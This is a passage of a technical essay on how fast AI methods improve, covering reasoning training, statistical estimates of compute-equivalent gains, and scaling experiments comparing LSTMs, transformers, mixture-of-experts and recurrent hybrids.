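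AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game without pretraining, because when it plays itself one side always wins, even if both play at random. A language model with random parameters writes only gibberish, so it needs pretraining before it can produce correct answers for a checker to reward.

DeepSeek's early experiments suggest that the success of reasoning training depends on the size of the model. Guo and colleagues first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which consistently failed to improve on the AIME, a mathematics competition, and started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. Epoch AI similarly judges that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

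But size isn't the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning also helped a small model with the right background. In the same DeepSeek paper, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics scored 22.3% on the AIME after reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for a version with conventional training. That model came out in August 2024, before o1, so it can't have learned from o1's outputs.

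In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller model, with one billion parameters, and tried reinforcement learning at many points during its pretraining. After only four billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, from about 2% to 18%, though some runs this early failed by chance. The gain was smaller on harder problems. Making the model four times larger improved its scores but didn't increase the gain from reinforcement learning. Pretraining on more mathematical text did increase that gain.

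The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning works when the base model already solves the problems occasionally, not only when the model is big. How big it must be to do that depends on the difficulty of the problems and on its training data. R1-Zero's base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code. Its training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek did not add deliberately.

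### How the gains grow with compute

Developers soon spent much more on this stage. OpenAI trained o3, the successor to o1, with ten times as much reasoning compute, according to The Decoder. How far that can go depends on the shape of the curve. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study it and fitted the formula

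R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where *R* is the success rate, R₀ its starting value, *A* a ceiling, *C* the compute, *M* the compute that brings half the possible gain, and *B* the steepness. Take a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and let *B* be 1. It reaches 40% at *M*, 56% at ten times *M* and just under 60% at a hundred times *M*. A larger model in their experiments had a higher ceiling, so a developer who has nearly reached the ceiling can raise it by going back to improve the base model.

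Most runs stop too early to show where their ceiling is. In the middle of the S-curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points, so a straight line fits as well as the S-curve does. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two formulas and finds both reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute already used, but less reliable for coding and planning. Developers increase compute tenfold at a time, which is well beyond that range.

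In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model's pretraining loss very closely predicted its score after reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same general pattern.

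These results suggest that the method's advantage grows with scale. Forethought also expects this, though it calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. No one has published a curve of the method's compute-equivalent gain at different scales. Bansal and colleagues found that a model four times larger gained no more from the method than the smaller one, which is a reason for caution.

### Turning compute into content

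A third way to classify the method is as a means of producing content. The model uses compute to write millions of solutions, the checker picks out the good ones, and training stores what they have in common in the parameters. Hanson's definition of content included skills, routines and strategies, so a habit of checking arithmetic counts as content.

Researchers dispute whether that content is new. Some hold that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose its best existing approach more reliably. They point out that, given enough attempts, a base model can solve as many problems as the trained one, or more. Bansal and colleagues reproduced this result, but only after first training the model on worked solutions. When they applied reinforcement learning directly, the model also solved more problems within 32 attempts than it had before. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that on easy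 puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to choose moves it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also raised the probability of correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, and it sometimes made the model more confident in wrong moves.

A long solution that the base model would almost never have put together is new in practice, even if the model could already produce every step. The best evidence that such solutions are content is that other models can learn from copies of them. Guo and colleagues used R1 to help generate 800,000 examples, about three-quarters of them reasoning, and trained smaller models on them, which is called distillation. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, while one of the same size that went through its own large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. A distilled model with 1.5 billion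 parameters reached 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score. Small models can evidently learn strategies from ordinary text that they would struggle to discover themselves.

People still have to write the problems and the checkers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because they were hard to verify, and used reinforcement learning only briefly on tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable checker.

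Reasoning training had a large enough effect to count as the second major step after the transformer. It's harder to call it a second deep insight, because its main ideas had been public for years and DeepSeek already had the algorithm. The explanation that best fits its timing is that pretraining had finally given models enough human content to succeed sometimes, and compute and a checker could then produce more content. That is closer to Hanson's account than to Yudkowsky's, although Hanson expected projects to get most of their content from one another, whereas a single laboratory can now make much of its own.

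## Statistical estimates of how fast AI methods improve

The transformer and reasoning training are the best-known improvements in how developers build language models, but there have been many smaller ones. To estimate their combined effect, researchers record the training compute, release date and test score of past models, and fit a formula for how the score depends on compute. Later models tend to score higher than their compute alone would predict, and researchers attribute the difference, called the residual, to better methods. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as the economic growth that remains after accounting for added workers and machines.

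The usual unit is again the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a design from 2018 needs 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0, and one from 2021 needs only 2 × 10²⁰. The gain is 4, and the compute needed has halved every 18 months. Gains that don't interfere with each other multiply, so a further gain of 3 would bring the total to 12.

### Estimates from images and text

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this approach to 124 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

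They also divided the credit for higher accuracy between methods, compute and data. The split depends on the order in which the improvements are added, so they averaged over every possible order. Between pairs of well-known models, methods accounted for 25% to 70% of the improvement and compute for roughly 30% to 50%. Methods mattered most in the early years, before developers started spending heavily on compute.

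An earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that such figures depend heavily on the chosen level of performance. They calculated a halving time of 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, but only about three weeks for 88%. Early designs could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute, so almost any design that does reach it looks enormously more efficient.

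Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, turned to text, with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their formula was

L = A / (N · e^(gY))^α + B / (D · e^(hY))^β

where *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *Y* the number of years since a starting date. The constants *A*, *B*, α and β describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The other two, *g* and *h*, are the yearly rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token go further. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up, and the compute needed halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, or about 2.7 times less compute each year.

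The 95% interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference gave a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues calculated that better methods had helped as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. People often quote this figure, but it is very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 7.5 months gives about 22,000, while 8.4 months gives about 7,400. The ends of the first interval give 17 million and 190. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive, and they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

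Developers increased the actual compute used in training runs about a millionfold over the same period, so compute contributed more than methods did. Ho and colleagues attributed about 93% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3 to more parameters and data, and only 7% to better methods. Their estimate for methods also includes any improvement in the quality of the training text, because their formula counts tokens but doesn't measure their content. Some of what they credited to methods may therefore be content in Hanson's sense.

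They estimated that an older design would need 7.2 times as much compute to match the transformer, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The transformer lowered the loss by only 4.6%, but loss falls so slowly with compute that matching even this small improvement takes much more of it. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer's gain is about a fifth of the total gain from methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) used experiments to estimate the share at 72% for 2023 levels of compute.

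### Labs that choose their own compute

The formula assumes that every lab in a given year has equally good methods. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that this assumption can distort the result, because labs decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are.

If labs with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of their success to the data and understates progress in methods. If they use less data, the fit overstates progress. This might happen when a lab's methods are so much better that it is already ahead with a modest dataset and sees no reason to collect more. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the fit estimated 16.5% when labs with better methods used more data and 93% when they used less. These estimates depend on how much Whitfill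 assumed that labs differ.

A discrepancy in the measured effect of data suggests that the estimate for language models is too high. In experiments that hold methods fixed, the exponent β is about 0.37, so doubling the data removes about 23% of the part of the loss that depends on data. Ho and colleagues' fit put β at about 0.04, which means doubling the data removes only 3%. Because the fit attributes so little of the improvement to data, it has to attribute more to the passage of time. Whitfill's first guess was that the study overstates the rate of progress ninefold. If so, the halving time would be about six years instead of eight months, and the 22,000-fold gain would be only about threefold.

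A correction that large seems unlikely. Ho and colleagues left out the floor below which loss can't fall because they couldn't estimate it reliably from their data. Leaving it out makes data look less effective, but it should shrink the apparent effect of time by about the same proportion, so the estimated rate would stay about the same. Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. Translation is a different task, but a threefold gain in nine years is hard to reconcile with a 61-fold gain in three. Still, the direction of the bias is unknown, and the published intervals don't account for it.

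### Ten times a year, or four

Anson Ho, who led the language-model study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026 and called Whitfill's point potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The other estimates in the review have central values from 3 to 20 times a year, and their error ranges together run from about 1.1 to 300. Some track the least compute anyone needed to reach a chosen level of ability, which can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about five times less compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

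Ho's best guess was that improvements in methods and data together reduce the compute needed about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The estimate includes training after pretraining, though little is public about how much compute developers use for it. As a check, he compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used about the same compute and did much better on a general-knowledge test. That comparison gave a reduction of 2 to 5 times a year.

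Ho was suspicious of his own estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different. He suggested that much of the gain comes from better data, and much of the rest from applying a few improvements at ever larger scale.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has access to results that outsiders don't. In a 2025 essay, he wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements that multiply the value of its compute. Small improvements of about 1.2 times are frequent, medium ones of about 2 times are occasional, and very large ones of about 10 times are rare. He guessed that together they multiply the value of compute by about 4 each year.

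This sounds like Hanson's guess that insights follow something like a power law, but Amodei didn't say how many improvements of each size there are, and which size matters most depends on those numbers. One tenfold improvement is worth about three medium ones or thirteen small ones. If a company finds fifty small improvements for each tenfold one, the small ones together contribute nearly four times as much as the tenfold one. If it finds only five, the tenfold one contributes more than twice as much as the small ones combined.

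### Byrnes's reckoning

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and says he has never trained a language model, doubts that methods have improved nearly this fast. He tried to list the improvements and multiply their effects together. He counts the transformer as a very important idea, along with choosing the right settings for it. One of those settings, the balance between model size and amount of training data, was wrong until 2022. He estimates that everything else developers have done to the core learning method since 2018 amounts to less than a tenfold improvement, or around 30% a year.

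He allows a gain of up to 3 times for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 times for five well-known refinements together, and 2 times for tricks that the experiments he relied on had not tested. Multiplied together, these give a gain of at most 9 times. By these figures and Ho and colleagues' estimate of the transformer's gain, the transformer alone would be worth nearly as much as all the later changes combined.

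Byrnes argues that larger figures also include gains from better data and from tuning software to particular chips. Tuning takes endless work, but its gains are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. It can also lead to double counting. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buy more chips and fall to 40% because of the extra communication between them. If its engineers get it back to 60%, their work raises speed by a factor of 1.5. Anyone who credits that factor to better methods, and also counts the new chips as extra compute at 60% use, has counted the same gain twice.

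Published figures support him on this point. One of his readers noted that developers reached 30% of theoretical speed on a single chip in 2019, and Meta reached about 40% on 16,000 chips with Llama 3.1 in 2024. Most of the engineering work to keep large clusters efficient offset problems that the clusters had created.

Byrnes's case against Amodei is weaker. A fourfold gain every year for seven years would compound to about 16,000 times, and Byrnes thinks Amodei must believe in a total gain of at least 3,000 times. But Amodei described the rate in 2025, not the average since 2018, and companies now have many more researchers looking for improvements. Readers also listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the experiments behind Byrnes's figure had not covered, including a method of adjusting parameters that one reader estimated gave about a twofold gain. Byrnes first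 estimated the gain after the transformer at 3 to 5 times, and raised his estimate to 10 times after such comments.

Byrnes also excludes reasoning training from his tenfold figure because he doesn't count it as an efficiency improvement. A reader objected that it can count, since a smaller model with this training matches a larger one without it. Epoch AI measured it this way in its earlier estimate of about tenfold for reasoning models. Byrnes's figure is a reasonable estimate for one kind of improvement, but it doesn't show how much all the other kinds add.

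### Abilities that text prediction misses

Ho and colleagues judged models only by how well they predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this measure captures most of what matters. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly use intelligence that comes from training a better predictor on a very large amount of data. He proposes that companies use pretraining loss to help set shared limits on their models.

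Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149.

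An estimate of progress based on loss therefore leaves out reasoning training. Reasoning training works only on a base model that already solves some of the problems, as Pachocki could point out, but this doesn't explain how a model that predicts text better can end up less capable. Estimates based on benchmark scores do include reasoning training, but they may also count gains that developers made by preparing for those particular tests.

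### Few large ideas or many small ones

Suppose methods improve by a factor of 1,024 in ten years. That could come from ten ideas worth a factor of 2 each, two worth 32 each, or 38 worth about 1.2 each. All three histories average a doubling every year, and these formulas can give only that average because they assume steady improvement from the start. Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore both accept Ho's figure of tenfold a year without changing their minds about insights.

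Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of improvement had changed by comparing the halving time before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, but the estimates were too noisy for them to conclude much from it. Different labs also adopt an idea at different times, which makes a sudden advance look gradual.

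A single idea can look like a series of new ones if its benefit grows with scale. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design provides a 1.1-fold gain in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-fold gain in one of 10²⁵. As developers move to larger runs, the gain more than triples with no new invention. A dataset with models of many sizes from each year should in principle reveal this, as one of Byrnes's readers objected, but in practice compute has risen so closely with date that the fit can't separate them well.

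A sudden jump doesn't prove that there was one large idea. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, when it succeeded, could apply two years of ordinary research all at once. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the curve whether this is right. Ho and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation in their own data, and wrote that experiments are better suited to measuring the value of a particular innovation.

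## Experiments that compare architectures at different scales

Researchers can train an old design and a new one on the same text and compare how much compute each needs. Such experiments can separate the effects of changes that are mixed together in records of past models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (first published in November 2025 and since revised) to find out which innovations could have produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

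### Replacing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, made from parts that had become standard by 2023. They replaced one part at a time with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer part | Older part | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each part of a layer | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
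| AdamW, which adapts the size of the adjustment for each parameter | Plain gradient descent, which doesn't | 1.67 |
| Positions marked by rotating queries and keys | Positions marked by sine and cosine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU function in the small networks | GeLU function | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training | Two older schedules | Under 1.05 |

Each of these changes improves efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlap. The team reversed four of them at once to build something like the transformer of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as this older version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the same method predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Comparing single training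 runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7 for the first comparison and 5.9 for the second, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but both are still below the predictions.

Gundlach and colleagues explain this by imagining a modern car with the engine of a Ford Model T. The engine would probably run worse than it did in the Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Someone who tested every part this way would overestimate what each one had contributed. The same problem affects any estimate that multiplies separately measured improvements, as Byrnes's does. It also weakens the case that progress came from many small innovations, since a dozen 1.2-fold gains may combine to much less than the ninefold gain found by multiplying them.

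### Why the transformer's lead grows

To see how more compute affects the designs, the team trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text. They took the best results at each level of compute, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, and fitted the scaling law L = L₀ + a · C^(−b).

| Design | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
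| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent *b*, so the newer parts give about the same advantage at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so its loss falls more slowly as compute increases, and the transformer's lead grows.

Suppose an LSTM trained with compute C₁ reaches the same loss as a transformer trained with C₂. Then

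a₁ · C₁^(−b₁) = a₂ · C₂^(−b₂)

where *a*₁ and *b*₁ belong to the LSTM, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ to the transformer. Solving for C₁ and dividing by C₂ gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C₁ / C₂ = (a₁ / a₂)^(1/b₁) · C₂^(b₂/b₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If the transformer's exponent is larger, the gain grows with compute. Here b₂/b₁ − 1 is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4, near the edge of the tested range.

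These figures count arithmetic operations, so they leave out the time that chips spend idle, which Vaswani and colleagues' original comparison included. The transformer still does better, by a growing margin.

If the fitted curves are extended backwards, they cross at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, where the transformer would have no lead. A researcher with very little compute could therefore have tried the transformer and dropped it. But Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, researchers with a lot of compute in 2026 would find that even a badly built one obviously beat an LSTM, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. More compute makes such an idea more valuable and easier to recognise, so insight and compute are not really separate causes here.

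### The balance between size and data

The second scale-dependent improvement corrected earlier advice about how to use compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model and relatively little into more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Later researchers traced the mistake in the 2020 advice to the study's small models, its way of counting parameters, and a warm-up period that was not shortened for shorter training runs.

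For a training run of 10²² FLOP, the 2020 advice implies about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens. The usual rule from the Chinchilla work, 20 tokens per parameter, implies about 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens for the same compute.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of the mistake by putting both sets of choices into Chinchilla's formula for loss. The two give almost the same result at 10¹⁹ FLOP. At larger scales, the researchers calculate that the correction improves compute efficiency by a factor of 3.4 at 10²² FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴. They acknowledge that developers may not have followed the 2020 advice, but GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens are much closer to it than to Chinchilla's rule.

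The correction was a valuable discovery, but it is hard to call it an insight into how minds work, because Kaplan and colleagues had asked the right question and measured the answer badly. It also implied that developers should put more of their budget into text, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content better than Yudkowsky's emphasis on design.

### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM at that scale. The transformer with the 2020 balance of size and data accounts for a factor of 352, the corrected balance for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6.

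Because these factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is to count doublings. The total is about 11.7 doublings, of which the transformer provides 8.5, the corrected balance 1.9 and the rest 1.4. The transformer and the corrected balance, the two scale-dependent changes, make up 88% of the total, and the transformer alone 72%. Ho and colleagues estimated a much lower share for the transformer, partly because they used a formula in which its benefit was the same at every scale.

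The November 2025 version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930, about twice the revised total, but attributed a similar share to the scale-dependent changes. Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the revised one. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations could explain that difference, but so could a small error in the measured slopes.

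Taken at face value, the result is the best quantitative evidence for Yudkowsky's expectation that a few ideas matter far more than the rest. But developers got the transformer's factor of 352 only because they bought enough compute to reach it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress in methods since 2012 may come to a factor of only 20 for someone training a model with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Chips that doubled in efficiency every two years would have gained a factor of 32 in a decade, so at that smaller scale Hanson would be right that hardware mattered more.

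### Progress compared with what?

If an improvement depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a modern mixture-of-experts transformer of the same design every year, using steadily more compute. The company's methods appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. They show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer, because the researchers assumed that mixture of experts gives a factor-of-two advantage at every scale.

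Both measurements are correct, but only the second would show whether the company had invented anything recently. Statistical estimates that start with the models of 2012 are closer to the first.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. The researchers fitted their curves to results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, and their largest transformer would have used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so they measured the slopes over little more than one order of magnitude of compute and extrapolated them over almost five.

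Small errors in a slope therefore have a large effect on the total gain. If the gap between the exponents of the transformer and the LSTM were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in all these cases, so the estimate of their share is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

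The LSTM might also have performed better if it had been trained differently. The team tuned its learning rate at each size, checked that two layers did worse than one, and found that it learned better without dropout. But they had little published work on scaling LSTMs to guide them, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. Better tuning has shrunk this kind of gap before. Plain gradient descent was thought to be much worse than Adam-type methods at training transformers until other researchers found settings that made it nearly as good. The team also backpropagated through only 32 tokens at a time in the LSTM, which limited what it could learn about distant words.

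Other choices may have hurt the transformer. Each passage was only 128 tokens long, which gave the transformer little chance to use its direct access to words far back in a text. An earlier study of speech models by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, which makes the direction of the result more believable. The size of the effect at 10²² FLOP is still a guess, because nobody has trained an old-fashioned LSTM at that scale.

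The researchers also ran no experiments on different training texts, ways of splitting text into tokens, or mixture of experts, and relied on other people's estimates for these innovations.

### Mixture of experts

Gundlach and colleagues assumed a factor of two for mixture of experts, which is probably too low for large models. Each token passes through only a few of a layer's experts, so a model can have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to find out how much this helps.

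One set of experiments varied the number of experts from 2 to 256 while keeping the arithmetic per token constant. Loss fell as the number of experts rose, even when only 0.8% of them were active at a time. The advantage over an ordinary ("dense") model also grew with compute. For a model with about 3% of its experts active, the researchers' fitted formula implies that each tenfold increase in compute raises this advantage by roughly a quarter. They predicted a more than sevenfold advantage at 10²² FLOP.

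They tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. The first was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The second had 17.5 billion but used only 0.85 billion for each token, so it needed about a seventh of the arithmetic. The second model reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a range of benchmarks.

As in the comparison of LSTMs and transformers, one feature accounted for most of the benefit. Most of the other design choices that Tian and colleagues examined mattered much less. Varying the share of arithmetic given to attention from 20% to 50% had little effect, and using dense layers at the start of the network made almost no difference. The size of each expert did matter, but the best size stayed about the same at every scale.

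Researchers still disagree about how large the gain is. Forethought cites another paper that estimates a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP. A reader of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the MIT team's summary on the forum LessWrong, suggested that older studies found such small gains because they trained sparse and dense models the same way, which underrates the sparse ones. According to the reader, a model that uses one expert in eight needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model to perform at its best, and a model that uses one in 32 needs six times as many. The reader estimated that, with the right number of tokens for each model, the gains are factors of about 3 and 6, respectively.

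*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, however, describes conditions in which adding experts mainly shifts the scaling curve down without making it steeper. Comparing models by arithmetic alone also overstates the advantage of mixture-of-experts models, because chips spend time moving tokens between experts. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Olmo Hybrid* that the effective training efficiency of mixture-of-experts models is roughly 50% to 80% of a dense model's.

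The MIT team assumed a factor of 2 for mixture of experts. Using Tian and colleagues' figure of 7 instead would raise the team's total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. Mixture of experts would then have contributed more than the corrected balance of model size and data, though the transformer would still have contributed far more than either.

### Rivals to the transformer

The transformer accounts for a large share of the gains, but another design might have done as well. For several years, experiments on text suggested that it was at least hard to beat. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt many published modifications of the transformer in a single code base and found that most of them made no meaningful difference (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*). In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures in *Scaling Laws vs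 Model Architectures*. The best design changed with model size, and the plain transformer improved most consistently with scale, even where it wasn't the best.

The result was different for images. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained a convolutional network, which combines each part of an image with its neighbours, on about four billion labelled images. The network, a 2021 design, did as well on ImageNet as transformers that had used similar amounts of compute. Researchers had widely believed that transformers overtake convolutional networks once there is enough data. For recognising images, at least, the transformer seems to have been one good option among several.

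Recurrent networks have since caught up on text. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, has worked with colleagues on a successor, xLSTM. It replaces attention with a recurrent memory that chips can train in parallel, but like the transformer, it alternates between layers that connect positions and small networks that process each position separately. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the dense transformer design of Meta's Llama 2 in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest runs used 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, several hundred thousand times as much as the MIT team's.

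At every level of compute, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer. Beck and colleagues suggest this is because recurrence takes less arithmetic than attention on passages of 8,192 tokens, so the same compute could train a larger xLSTM. When each design used its compute as well as possible, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size had about the same loss. Unlike the LSTM in the MIT experiments, this recurrent network doesn't fall further behind the transformer as compute grows. Something other than recurrence itself must therefore explain the old LSTM's shallow curve.

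Several of these researchers helped to develop xLSTM and work for a company built around it. Llama 2 was a 2023 design without mixture of experts. The researchers also measured how well the models predict text, a measure that can hide a weakness at finding a particular detail in a long document.

### Mixing recurrence with attention

Most developers who have brought recurrence back have combined it with attention. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, ran the cleanest large comparison. Merrill and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in the institute's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 transformer with a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet. They kept the size, the data and nearly all the settings the same, and trained the new model on up to six trillion tokens. It matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and matched the transformer's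 score on a broad test of knowledge with 49% fewer.

After further training on selected data, the hybrid was ahead in every main group of benchmarks. It also did better on long documents, scoring 76.9 to the transformer's 70.9 on a test with 64,000 tokens of text when the team used the same method to extend both models to long texts. With a newer method, the hybrid scored 85.0. The transformer kept a very small lead on two extra tests, one of programming and one of mathematics.

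The team also trained smaller models of both kinds, with 60 million to about a billion parameters, and fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data. They could not statistically distinguish the two architectures' exponents. With the exponents held equal, the coefficient of the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because loss falls slowly as data increases, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to make up this 12% difference. When the team let the exponents differ, the hybrid's projected saving in tokens rose from 1.3 times at a billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. That projection goes well beyond the tested sizes, and the error range for the hybrid's predicted advantage in loss at 10²² FLOP includes zero.

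A saving of less than twofold is useful to a company with a large computing bill, but it is much smaller than the gain from moving from the LSTM to the transformer. The hybrid looks like a refinement of the same kind as mixture of experts, rather than the start of a new scaling curve.

Attention and recurrence work well together because they are good at different things. Merrill and colleagues trained small models on short programs to show this. In one task, a program repeatedly swapped the contents of five variables, and the model had to give the final value of one of them. The recurrent network was almost perfect however many swaps there were, because it could update its memory after each one. The transformer's accuracy dropped rapidly as the number of swaps grew. In another task, the model had to look up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. The transformer did this almost perfectly.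 With 128 entries, the recurrent network was right only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because its fixed memory couldn't hold the whole list. A third task required both skills, and only a hybrid of the two architectures mastered it.

The result depends on the type of recurrence. State-space models such as Mamba, another family of networks with a fixed-size memory, use simpler updates and, like transformers, have trouble with long series of swaps. Gated DeltaNet can represent a swap only after a small change to its formula, and without that change the hybrid did much worse at the first and third tasks. Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that a network able to represent more kinds of computation can learn more from each token, even in ordinary text, but they leave the testing to others.

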